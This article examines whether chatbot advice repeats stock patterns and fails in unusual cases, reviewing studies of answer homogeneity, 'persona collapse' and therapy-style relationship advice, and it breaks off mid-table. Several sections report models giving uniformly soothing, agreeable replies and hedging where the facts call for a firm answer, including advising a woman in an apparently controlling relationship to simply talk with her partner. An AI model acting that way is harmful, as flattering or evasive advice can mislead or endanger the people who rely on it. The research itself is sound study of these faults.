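# Does advice from language models repeat common patterns and fail in novel situations?

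## What is claimed, and how a language model produces advice

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) lists health, intimate relationships, finance and education among the subjects on which people now consult them. Professionals also ask them about contracts, hiring and strategy. People who ask chatbots for advice often complain that it is generic and that it fails when their case is unusual.

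For example, *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) gave a language model a post from Reddit's relationship advice forum, where users post questions and vote on the replies. The man who wrote it had saved for eight years while living with his parents. His girlfriend of three years rented and earned less than he did, and he resented that the cost of buying a house would fall on him. He asked whether he should break up with her. The model's reply thanked him for sharing his feelings, gave advice under headings such as "Acknowledge Your Feelings" and "Open Communication", and ended with an offer of further help. The forum's top-voted reply told him to break up with his girlfriend because she deserved someone better.

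Those headings don't depend on the house, the eight years or the difference in income, and would suit a letter about a jealous husband just as well. Van Nuenen used inexpensive models, so the wording is an example of a stock reply and may differ from what the best models of late 2026 would write. But those models still have some of the same habit. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, warns that its GPT-6 Astra model tends towards detailed, formatted responses and "may use recurring phrases across sessions". Repeating phrases is a milder fault than repeating recommendations, since two replies can share wording and still give different advice.

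### Two claims that people tend to run together

Fortune (2026) reported on researchers, led from Esade Business School in Barcelona, who coined the word "trendslop" for the tendency of language models to recommend whatever matches current management buzzwords over what suits the scenario. The word covers both the claim that models give many people the same answer and the claim that they go wrong when a case is unfamiliar.

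The claim that advice repeats common patterns and the claim that it fails in novel situations need different evidence. To test for repetition, somebody has to put one question to a model many times, or to many models, and see how often the same recommendation comes back. A single reply cannot prove repetition, however bland it is. The recommendation that a model gives most often to a given kind of question is its default answer, and the similarity among answers to the same open question is their homogeneity. A failure on an unfamiliar case can show up in one reply, provided that somebody knows the right answer for that case.

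Suppose many people ask whether to negotiate the salary in a job offer, and the default answer is yes. Most have an ordinary offer, but a few have a letter saying that the salary is fixed and that the employer will treat any counter-offer as a refusal.

| | Right for this person | Wrong for this person |
|---|---|---|
| **Common answer:** negotiate | The employer expects a counter-offer and has room to pay more | The letter fixes the salary and treats a counter-offer as a refusal |
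| **Unusual answer:** accept at once | The letter fixes the salary and treats a counter-offer as a refusal | The employer expects a counter-offer and has room to pay more |

Real advice can fall into any of these cells. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance*, describes chatbot answers that were mostly accurate and highly generalised. These fall largely under "common and right", though a general answer may leave out detail that a particular person needs. A common answer can also be wrong for everybody. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes one way this happens in medicine, where outdated information is more plentiful than new information and models can favour it for that reason. More varied advice is not necessarily better either. Kumar, Vold and colleagues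 (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, measure variety and quality separately. When they trained a model to imitate the more varied replies of human advisers, raters thought the advice was worse.

The claims are logically independent, but a model that repeats common advice can fail in unusual cases. Suppose negotiating is right for 90 of every 100 people who ask. A model that tells all 100 to negotiate is right 90 per cent of the time, but wrong for all ten people with the odd letter, who most needed advice. Its average score hides this failure. Another model might tell the same 90 to negotiate and the other ten to accept. Its answers would be almost as repetitive, but right for everyone.

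### How a reply arises

The process begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the procedure with the line "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that "had" becomes more probable after "Mary". It then does the same for "Mary had", and so on through the collection. For GPT-6 Astra, the collection held more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It included web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and synthetic text generated by other models.

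A model at this stage continues text and does not yet give advice. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes a small model, fresh from pretraining, that was given a request for three causes of the First World War. The model continued the text as if the request had been posted on a homework-help website, adding user names, identification numbers and post times. If someone asks such a model "What should I do?", it may just produce more questions.

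Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the kind of answer they want. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two forms of it. In one, people compare answers, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. In the other, it is rewarded for results that a computer can verify, such as the solution to a mathematical problem or a program that runs.

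Questions such as whether to leave a partner have no answer key, so demonstrations and ratings presumably have more influence on how a model answers them, which is one cause of repetition. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has crowd workers choose between answers, while OpenAI has also had experienced professionals create training material that represents their work. The friendly acknowledgement and tidy headings that the man with the savings received are typical products of post-training, according to the University of New Mexico explainer.

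Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. When a question arrives, the model computes

P(next token | all tokens so far, θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and the bar means "given". The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. This drawing is called sampling. Each token becomes part of the input for those after it, so a reply that has begun by recommending negotiation will usually go on to give reasons for negotiating.

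Suppose a reply to the job-offer question has reached the words "My advice is to", and the model gives "negotiate" a probability of 60 per cent, "accept" 30 per cent and "wait" 10 per cent. Of 100 people who ask, about 60 will read that they should negotiate. A setting called temperature, T, can change these shares by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the share of "negotiate" rises to 78 per cent. At T = 2 it falls to 47 per cent, but "negotiate" is still the most common answer. CSET notes that always taking the most probable word can make text formulaic or repetitive, which is why developers leave some randomness in the choice. With many current models, the user cannot adjust the temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode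 without reasoning.

Reasoning here means writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that gets ground and then drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with each line of the riddle and correctly answered coffee bean. Developers train models to reason through more reinforcement learning, in which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The steps are also tokens, so they change the probabilities of the tokens that follow. If the chain of thought mentions the clause about counter-offers, "accept" can become far more probable after "My advice is to".

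A contract that the user attaches or a web page that the model retrieves also becomes part of the text on which the next token depends. The software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated attempts is called its harness, and it provides much of what people take for the model's own ability. Bertina and Shakeri point out that the model alone retains nothing from one conversation to the next; a chatbot can use facts about a user's job or family from earlier conversations because other software stored them and put them back into the prompt. Search can supply information that is missing from the training data. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for collecting GPT-6 Astra's training data, so a tax rule from that October can reach the model only through a search or through the user.

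### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

A case can be unfamiliar to a model in several ways, and success with one kind says little about the others.

Some matters are rare or thinly documented, so little text about them went into training, even though some people know the answer. For example, an employer in Leeds might ask how long an Ethiopian employee's relatives will expect him to stay for a family funeral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models perform worse in languages with a small digital presence and on cultures that Western sources seldom cover. Developers try to fill such gaps, and OpenAI generates synthetic text for domains and languages where specialised material is scarce. Synthetic text can give a model more examples to train on, but the facts in it still need a source.

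An altered familiar case closely resembles a well-known one but differs in a fact that changes the right answer. The job offer with the fixed salary is an example. Its clause about counter-offers is a decisive fact, because the recommendation should change if the clause is removed. There is plenty of written advice on salary negotiation, but nearly all of it concerns offers without such a clause.

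A problem without precedent is one that nobody has solved yet, so no document contains the solution. An insurer faces one when it has to set terms for a type of vehicle that no company has sold before. It can still draw on well-documented material, such as accident statistics and liability law. A model advising the insurer would have to combine this material soundly rather than recall what others did.

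A model may also lack local facts because nobody wrote them down or nobody told it. Suppose a manager asks how to announce a reorganisation, and two years ago her predecessor told one team that it would never have to move. The promise was never recorded, and the manager may not know of it or think to mention it. Models also lack facts kept on a company's own systems until somebody supplies them, because Anthropic does not collect pages that require a password or sign-in, and OpenAI does not design its crawler, the program that gathers web pages, to enter password-protected ones. Greater ability helps here mainly if the model asks for what is missing. In a guide, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, but the guide also offers developers instructions that make it ask less.

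### Compared with what?

Neither complaint means much without a baseline to compare the model's advice with. Ten career advisers might also all say "negotiate", in which case ten identical chatbot replies would not be evidence of a problem peculiar to chatbots. Fortune suggests that AI assistance may present "an old problem in a new medium", and the "trendslop" researchers compare a model's strategic advice to that of "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". Human groups also have default answers. Van Nuenen observes that voting on the forum where the man asked about his girlfriend favours firm verdicts and advice to leave.

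The result also depends on which human the model is compared with. A model may give better advice than an average commenter and worse advice than the best one, so *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares model replies with the replies that Reddit users had voted highest. For an unfamiliar case, a specialist may be the fair comparison, but only if the specialist has the same facts as the model. A consultant who has never heard of the corridor promise will miss it just as a model does.

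Advice from a language model can also be compared with a web search, which may show many people the same first page of results but gives them several sources to choose from and usually lets them see who wrote each one. Comparing it with no advice at all tests whether people end up better off for having asked. That comparison needs care, because *People readily follow personal advice from AI (2025)* raises the possibility that people feel better after talking to a chatbot because the conversation was supportive, whatever it recommended. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the conversation, researchers need a group that has a friendly conversation with the same chatbot but receives no advice on its problem. For someone at work, the relevant baseline is usually a colleague who happens to be free, an hour of searching, or a decision made alone.

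## Measuring whether answers repeat

To find out whether a model repeats itself, a researcher first picks a set of open questions (questions with several acceptable answers). She asks several models each question many times, in a new conversation each time so that no reply can influence the next. Then she compares the replies, either by using software to score how similar the texts are or by labelling what each reply recommends and counting the labels. Finally, she compares the result with a baseline, such as people's answers to the same questions. Her choices at each step can make models look more or less repetitive than they are.

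### Questions that should have several answers

Homogeneity is a fault only where several answers are acceptable. If a hundred people ask how many divisors 196 has, all hundred should read "nine". Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort questions into eight types according to what would count as a meaningful difference between two good answers. Examples from five of the types show the range:

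| Question | Useful difference between answers |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different country |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method with the same result |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different perspective on the facts |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view |

Jain and colleagues group all advice with opinions, the type represented here by the Mother's Day question. Some requests for advice belong nearer the top of the table. For instance, the ten people whose job offer ruled out any negotiation should all be told to accept it. Someone who asks only "Should I negotiate my salary?" is asking an open question, because the answer depends on facts she hasn't mentioned.

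*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) makes a similar distinction between questions that have many valid answers because they leave out details and questions that have many even when the user has specified everything that matters. "Recommend me a good book", for example, leaves out the reader's age, interests and language. As a user adds details, the range of good answers can properly shrink, although more than one may remain.

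If researchers can list the valid answers to a question, they can measure coverage, the share of the list that appears in a model's replies. Kirsten and colleagues asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. None of the replies was wrong, but they named only about 6 per cent of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, and Einstein came up most often. When they asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave Euclid's proof every time, which is also correct, although mathematicians know at least 200 other proofs or variants.

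The same researchers also kept asking for new answers while ruling out the ones already given, and the models then produced many more. A model that gives a narrow set of replies may therefore still be able to produce others. The researchers don't want maximum variety everywhere, because a standard answer often serves the user well. A narrow range matters more when people want to compare options, or when many users receive the same few examples.

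### Scoring how similar two replies are

Practical advice rarely comes with a complete list of valid answers, so most studies measure how far the replies differ from one another. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, point in the same direction:

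cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Suppose each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) for one and (4, 3) for the other. The products add to 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at right angles score 0. Researchers usually report the average similarity over all pairs of replies to a question, and fifty replies form 1,225 pairs.

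This method takes little enough compute to run on millions of texts, but the score also rises when replies share a topic, length or format. Two replies that use the same headings and discuss the same job offer can score high even if one recommends negotiating and the other accepting.

Jain and colleagues tested how well embedding scores match human judgement. Eleven people marked each of 105 pairs of replies from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as meaningfully different or not. The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority's verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.63 for a measure based on shared vocabulary. Language models told what counts as a difference for each type of question did better, at 0.90 to 0.94. On advice and opinions, the embedding scores had a correlation of 0.79 and the instructed models agreed with the majority on every pair, though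 there were only 15 such pairs.

### Counting recommendations

Labelling deals with content directly. A person or a language model reads each reply, notes what it recommends, and groups the replies that recommend the same thing. The simplest summary is then the share of the default answer. The effective number takes the rest of the distribution into account as well:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

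where pᵢ is the share of answer i, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the different answers. The part in brackets is the entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict the next answer.

Suppose 80 per cent of replies to the job-offer question say "negotiate", 10 per cent "accept", 5 per cent "wait" and 5 per cent "ask for more holiday instead". The four terms, with the minus sign, are 0.179, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150. They sum to about 0.708, and exp(0.708) is about 2.0, so by this measure the replies are as varied as two equally common answers would be.

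An even split between "negotiate" and "accept" also has an effective number of 2, but it makes matching answers less likely. Two colleagues who put the same question to the model would get the same recommendation half the time with the even split, and about two-thirds of the time with shares of 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. In the second case, the shared recommendation would nearly always be "negotiate". Reports should therefore give the share of the top answer alongside the effective number. The effective number also depends on how finely the labeller divides the answers. If "negotiate by email" and "negotiate by phone" count as separate recommendations, the number goes up even though the advice is not meaningfully more varied.

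### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known measurement of repetition. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

The researchers started from 37,426 short English queries that real users had sent to GPT-4 models. They used GPT-4o to pick out those that could have several good answers, and named the resulting 26,070 open questions Infinity-Chat. People checked a sample of 100 and, by majority vote, judged 89 per cent to be open.

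The collection leans heavily towards writing tasks. Of its questions, 58 per cent involve creative content, while 4.1 per cent ask for personal advice and 2.2 per cent ask for help with a decision. One typical question asks for a motto for a social media page, and another asks for a tip on managing a team of coworkers. The results may therefore not hold to the same degree for advice.

Jiang and colleagues put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies per question from each. Their main results cover 25 of these models. They set the temperature to 1 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. They then used an OpenAI model to compute embeddings of the replies, which they compared in pairs.

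Within a single model, the average similarity of the 50 replies exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. As a baseline, the researchers paired replies at random from the whole pool, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Rewording a question made replies only slightly less similar. In a test with 30 questions and 42 models, replies to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for replies to different wordings of the same question.

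The researchers also took the 50 most similar replies to each question and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

Jiang and colleagues, for example, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They report that the 1,250 replies formed "just two primary clusters", a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

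### What the reanalysis changed

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They then used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to identify what each of the 750 replies compared time to.

A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent because 132 replies offered a choice of several metaphors. Counting every metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 6.23. Among the 617 replies that settled on a single metaphor, the river accounted for 85.1 per cent, so the effective number of 1.86 reflects one dominant metaphor, not two clusters.

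The original data showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the earlier replies, from 43 models, and found that 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but one dominant default answer with many rare alternatives is hardly less repetitive. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the reanalysis tried, which included love, travel and food.

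A more serious criticism is that the baseline pairs replies at random, so it might compare a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible replies to the same question will be more alike than that, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They separated the ideas once by having a language model label them and once by clustering the embeddings.

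| Pairs of replies | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different questions | about 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (clusters of embeddings) | 32% |
| Same question, same model, any ideas (original study) | 61% |

The last figure comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the original study's ordinary settings gave at least as high a share. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score near 0.8 isn't enough to show that two replies say the same thing. Much of the similarity in the original study came from answering the same question in a similar form, but the original pairs still passed the threshold 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas.

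Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same questions, so their results don't show how much of that remainder is peculiar to language models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a collection of human metaphors for time might also contain many rivers. The count of eight models per group is hard to interpret without a human comparison too. The count would be 1 if each group came from a single model, and about 22 if groups of 50 replies were drawn at random from all 25 models. Eight lies between the two, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

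Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The replies they collected from mostly newer models did confirm one of the original measurements. The average similarity between replies from the same model was 0.805, so the newer generation still repeated itself, although rewording the request increased the measured variety.

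### People as the baseline

The following month, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with human answers. It used 390 questions in 13 languages, and volunteers had already written about three answers to each question. Twenty-three models then answered each question 50 times.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
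| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, since both compare different respondents with each other. Their gap is 0.093. The larger gap of 0.200 comes from comparing one model with several people, because one person can't answer the same question afresh 50 times. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model. That is a good reason to care about the larger gap when considering a whole population of users, but the gap doesn't show that one model repeats itself more than one person would.

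This work includes human answers, which addresses one criticism, but it only partly addresses the other, that similarity scores pick up form as well as ideas. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, averaging 2,337 characters against 585. To check whether length or the choice of embedding model explained the result, the researchers repeated the same-model comparison with two other embedding models, with a count of shared four-character sequences, and with every text cut off at 500 characters. The gap was positive in all 13 languages each time.

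The researchers did not label the ideas or run these checks on the comparison between different models and different people, so the fairest figure rests on one embedding model and on texts of very unequal length. The average similarity between models, 0.750, is only a little above the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for replies with different ideas. The two studies used different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but models with an average of 0.750 could still give many different recommendations. The researchers also tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and left out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

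Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. This may be partly because the smallest models wrote incoherent text in some languages other than English, which lowers similarity scores. More generally, the better a model could translate into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were, so low similarity can be a sign of bad answers.

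Two other comparisons with people add to the evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, but the size of the difference varies by task and measure. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how models and people rated emotions on a six-point scale. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o with its default instructions produced the least varied pool of ideas. When it took on different personas and reasoned step by step, its ideas were more varied than people's on one measure and less varied on another. The size of the gap also depended on how many ideas the researchers compared at once.

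### Chatbots and web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 language models with Google on 155 topics, including general subjects such as nuclear weapons as well as historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, both with and without retrieved web pages. A language model then split the replies into about 70 million single claims, and other software grouped the claims that implied each other.

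The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic. A long list of claims turns up more rare ones than a short list does, so differences in sample size would distort the comparison. Drawing the same number of claims from each model would also distort it, because that number may cover everything a repetitive model would produce but only a small part of what a varied one would. The researchers therefore reduced the models' samples until each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its model would produce.

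The effective number of claims per topic averaged 3,110 for Google's top 40 pages and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied of the 27 models. The search results were at least 18.7 per cent more varied, and the gap would have been larger if the web sample had been as complete as the others.

The gap had been shrinking, with newer versions generally making more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen. Giving a model retrieved web pages raised the effective number of claims by about 657 on average, from roughly 940. Within a generation, larger models made somewhat less varied claims than smaller ones. The comparison ends with GPT-5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the trend suggests a new test could find a narrower gap.

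For topics tied to a particular country, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version was significantly better represented for five of the eight countries, and the local version was not significantly better represented for any. Someone who asks in English about an issue in another country is therefore more likely to get the account written by English speakers.

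These figures describe what a large group of users would encounter collectively. One person sends one or two requests, and someone who searches probably opens a few pages rather than forty. The measure also gives the same weight to a false or irrelevant claim as to a true and useful one. It counts claims about a topic, but not the recommendation that advice ends in. Two chatbots could list the same facts about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages but recommend different types.

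## What studies of personal and business advice found

Little of this evidence comes from studies of advice. Other researchers have studied advice directly, mostly on personal problems and business strategy. Their results are stronger evidence that models repeat themselves than that the advice is bad.

### Five approaches to a personal problem

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar and colleagues tested whether language models comfort or challenge people depending on the situation, as good advisers do. They scored every reply on two scales and used both scores to sort the replies into five classes. The first scale runs from −1 (confrontational) to +1 (soothing). The second runs from −2, for replies that distort the facts or take the decision away from the person, to +2, for replies that help the person understand the situation and make a choice.

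Suppose a woman has missed three deadlines and blames her manager. Some invented replies show how the classes differ:

| Approach | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Supports her and helps her decide | "That sounds exhausting. Could you have warned him about any of the three?" |
| Stoic | Challenges her and helps her decide | "Three missed deadlines is a pattern. Which part of it is yours?" |
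| Technician | Gives neutral, practical help | "Every Monday, send him a list of your tasks with a date for each." |
| Enabler | Comforts her without helping her face the facts | "You did nothing wrong. He is impossible." |
| Doomer | Challenges her without offering a way forward | "He will fire you whatever you do now." |

The researchers used 1,280 posts from 13 Reddit forums, on subjects ranging from personal finance to domestic violence. In one forum, users judge whether a poster behaved badly. The researchers split that forum's posts by verdict, which gave them 14 contexts in total. For each post, they compared the top-rated comment with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models in late 2025. These models saw the post but not the forum's name. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored all the replies.

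By its scores, 91.3 to 99.8 per cent of replies took the Healer approach, depending on the model, compared with 46.2 per cent of the human comments. The effective number of approaches, which can range from 1 to 5, was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse", and it appeared in every context. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 93 per cent of the top comments took an approach other than Healer. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 26 per cent of these cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in at most 1.1 per cent of cases in any context.

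The size of the gap depends on which model does the scoring. The researchers had two other models score the same replies, with these results:

| Scoring model | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of Healers** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 13.8% | 78.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.5% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 65.4% |
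| **Effective number of approaches** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3.87 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 4.65 | 2.10 | 2.82 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.37 | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.78 |

In all three scorers' ratings, the models varied less than people, but only GPT-5.4-nano rated nearly every reply from all three models as taking the same approach. It was also imprecise. On the scale for facts and choice, it matched one researcher's score for only 46.8 per cent of 427 test replies, although it came within one point for 84.1 per cent.

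The Healer class also includes replies with a neutral tone that engage with the person's own choices, so "reassuring" doesn't describe all Healers. By GPT-5.4-nano's scores, 41 per cent of the human comments were Enablers or Doomers. Without those two classes, the effective number for people drops to about 1.9, against 1.0 to 1.2 for the models. People still varied their approach more than the models did, but much of their variety came from comments that few would want a model to copy.

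The same approach can also lead to different recommendations. A Healer, for example, can advise one person to leave a job and another to stay. The figures therefore show that models treat people in much the same manner, but they don't measure how often models tell people to do the same thing.

Advice given in a uniform manner can be wrong for a particular case. Kumar and colleagues also studied OLMo 3, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used a language model to pick out situations where good advice would have to question the poster's account. The standard OLMo assistant questioned the account constructively in only about 16 per cent of these situations.

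The Allen Institute had published versions of OLMo 3 from each stage of training, so the researchers could also see when its style of reply changed. Healers made up 26.9 per cent of replies after pretraining, 70.2 per cent after the model had learned from demonstrations, 78.2 per cent after training on preferred answers, and 74.0 per cent in the final version. The other two scorers' results also showed a large rise. The results for variety differed. Between the first version and the last, the effective number fell from 3.73 to 2.33 in GPT-5.4-nano's scoring but rose slightly in the other two, which had put most of the pretrained model's replies into the Enabler class. The pretrained model also received its questions in a different format from the later versions. Post-training seems to have made OLMo 3 more supportive, but whether it made the model less varied depends on the scorer.

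### Therapy language and advice to leave

Van Nuenen avoided relying on unreliable scorers by counting words and phrases from fixed lists. His study of Reddit's relationship forum, the source of the example of the man with the savings, compared the top comments on 11,565 posts with replies from four inexpensive models. The models used therapy vocabulary, such as "boundaries" and "healing", between 4.7 and 11.0 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.4 times for the commenters.

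The models also used this vocabulary more evenly across topics than people did. Van Nuenen measured this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across topics divided by the average), which is 0 when use is equal on every topic. It was 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for people, who used therapy language freely on some topics and hardly at all on others. For example, one woman asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more. The top comment told her to split it in proportion to income, 60/40 if he made 50 per cent more. A model told her to honour her "boundaries around financial security" and stay open to his perspective, advice that would fit almost any quarrel about money.

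Van Nuenen also measured a recommendation, by comparing how often replies used the language of leaving and of staying. A higher ratio means more talk of leaving. He calculated it for all posts and for 153 posts on which at least 70 per cent of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving:

| Source of advice | All posts | Posts where most commenters favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
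| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The gap between people and models is widest on the posts where commenters agreed most. Van Nuenen concludes that the models hold back however clear the situation is. But his figures also show that the models' default caution varied with the case, since their ratios rose by 40 to 70 per cent on the clear posts, compared with 50 per cent for the commenters. He also chose these posts because people had talked about leaving, which favours a wide gap.

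Cautious advice can be dangerous in some of these cases. One woman's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter called this abuse and told her to leave, but a model responded with a question about whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel. If the commenter was right about him, following the model's suggestion could put her at risk. Nobody followed up to check, and strangers who read only one side of a story can also be too quick to recommend a breakup. Van Nuenen uses the forum as a baseline for comparison and doesn't claim that its advice is better.

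Different models could also give the same person quite different advice. Another woman's boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his flat. DeepSeek's model listed his faults and ended with the word "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano thanked her for her honesty and set out seven numbered sections.

### Which advice raters preferred

So far, people judging single replies have mostly preferred the models' replies to human ones, despite their narrower range. *When AI Gives Advice* used 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each post came with four unlabelled replies: the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters included teachers, personnel staff, coaches and counsellors. On average, they rated the models' replies as more effective, clearer and more supportive than the human comments. They also ranked the models'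 replies higher overall, and the gap grew when raters considered which advice would help most over several months.

GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, although the difference in the rankings was not statistically significant. GPT-5 does better on mathematics and reasoning tests, but its advice did not get better ratings.

Raters also found the models' replies better "tailored to the recipient's unique situation or needs". This does not rule out the complaint that the answer could have been given to anyone, because someone who reads one reply to one post cannot know what the model told other people. A reply can mention a student's exams, part-time job and poor sleep, and still give the same recommendation everybody gets. To test whether the advice depended on the person's situation, the researchers would have had to change a decisive fact in the post and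 see whether the recommendation changed too.

Part of the models' advantage may have come from presentation. In a second experiment, with 49 raters and 25 of the posts, the researchers had a language model fill gaps in the top human comment while keeping the writer's message. Raters placed the edited human advice first overall, ahead of similarly edited advice from GPT-4o, which came first for long-term benefit. The experiment doesn't separate polish from any substance the editing could have added, but it shows that a human idea can compete when a model helps present it.

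The persona study tested variety more directly by training OLMo 3 to imitate human advisers in three ways. This raised the effective number of approaches from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the level of the human replies. A group of 178 people with experience of giving advice then compared the results without knowing which model had written what. They placed each imitator above the standard assistant in only about a quarter of their rankings, whether they considered what the poster would want to hear now or what would help in the longer term. On a seven-point scale, they rated the imitators' advice 1.5 to 1.6 points lower than the assistant's for truth and accountability, and more than a point higher for potential harm.

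The imitators had learned to disagree, but often not constructively. Where a human adviser had taken the Stoic approach, 57 to 68 per cent of the imitators' replies were Doomers. Their poor ratings may also be partly due to training that damaged their general abilities. The imitator trained only on human replies scored 0.23 lower on a test of following instructions and 0.18 lower on a test of school mathematics, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying people's comments was therefore a bad way to add variety. Other training methods in the same study made the approach fit the situation better without this loss of quality.

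Raters in both studies judged advice meant for someone else, and neither study measured whether the advice helped the person who had asked for it. The persona study also fell well short of its planned 300 participants.

### Seven business choices

The best-known study of business advice counts recommendations directly. It is the source of the word "trendslop". Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) described it in the Harvard Business Review, under the title *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They asked models to pick one side in each of seven choices:

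| Choice | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|
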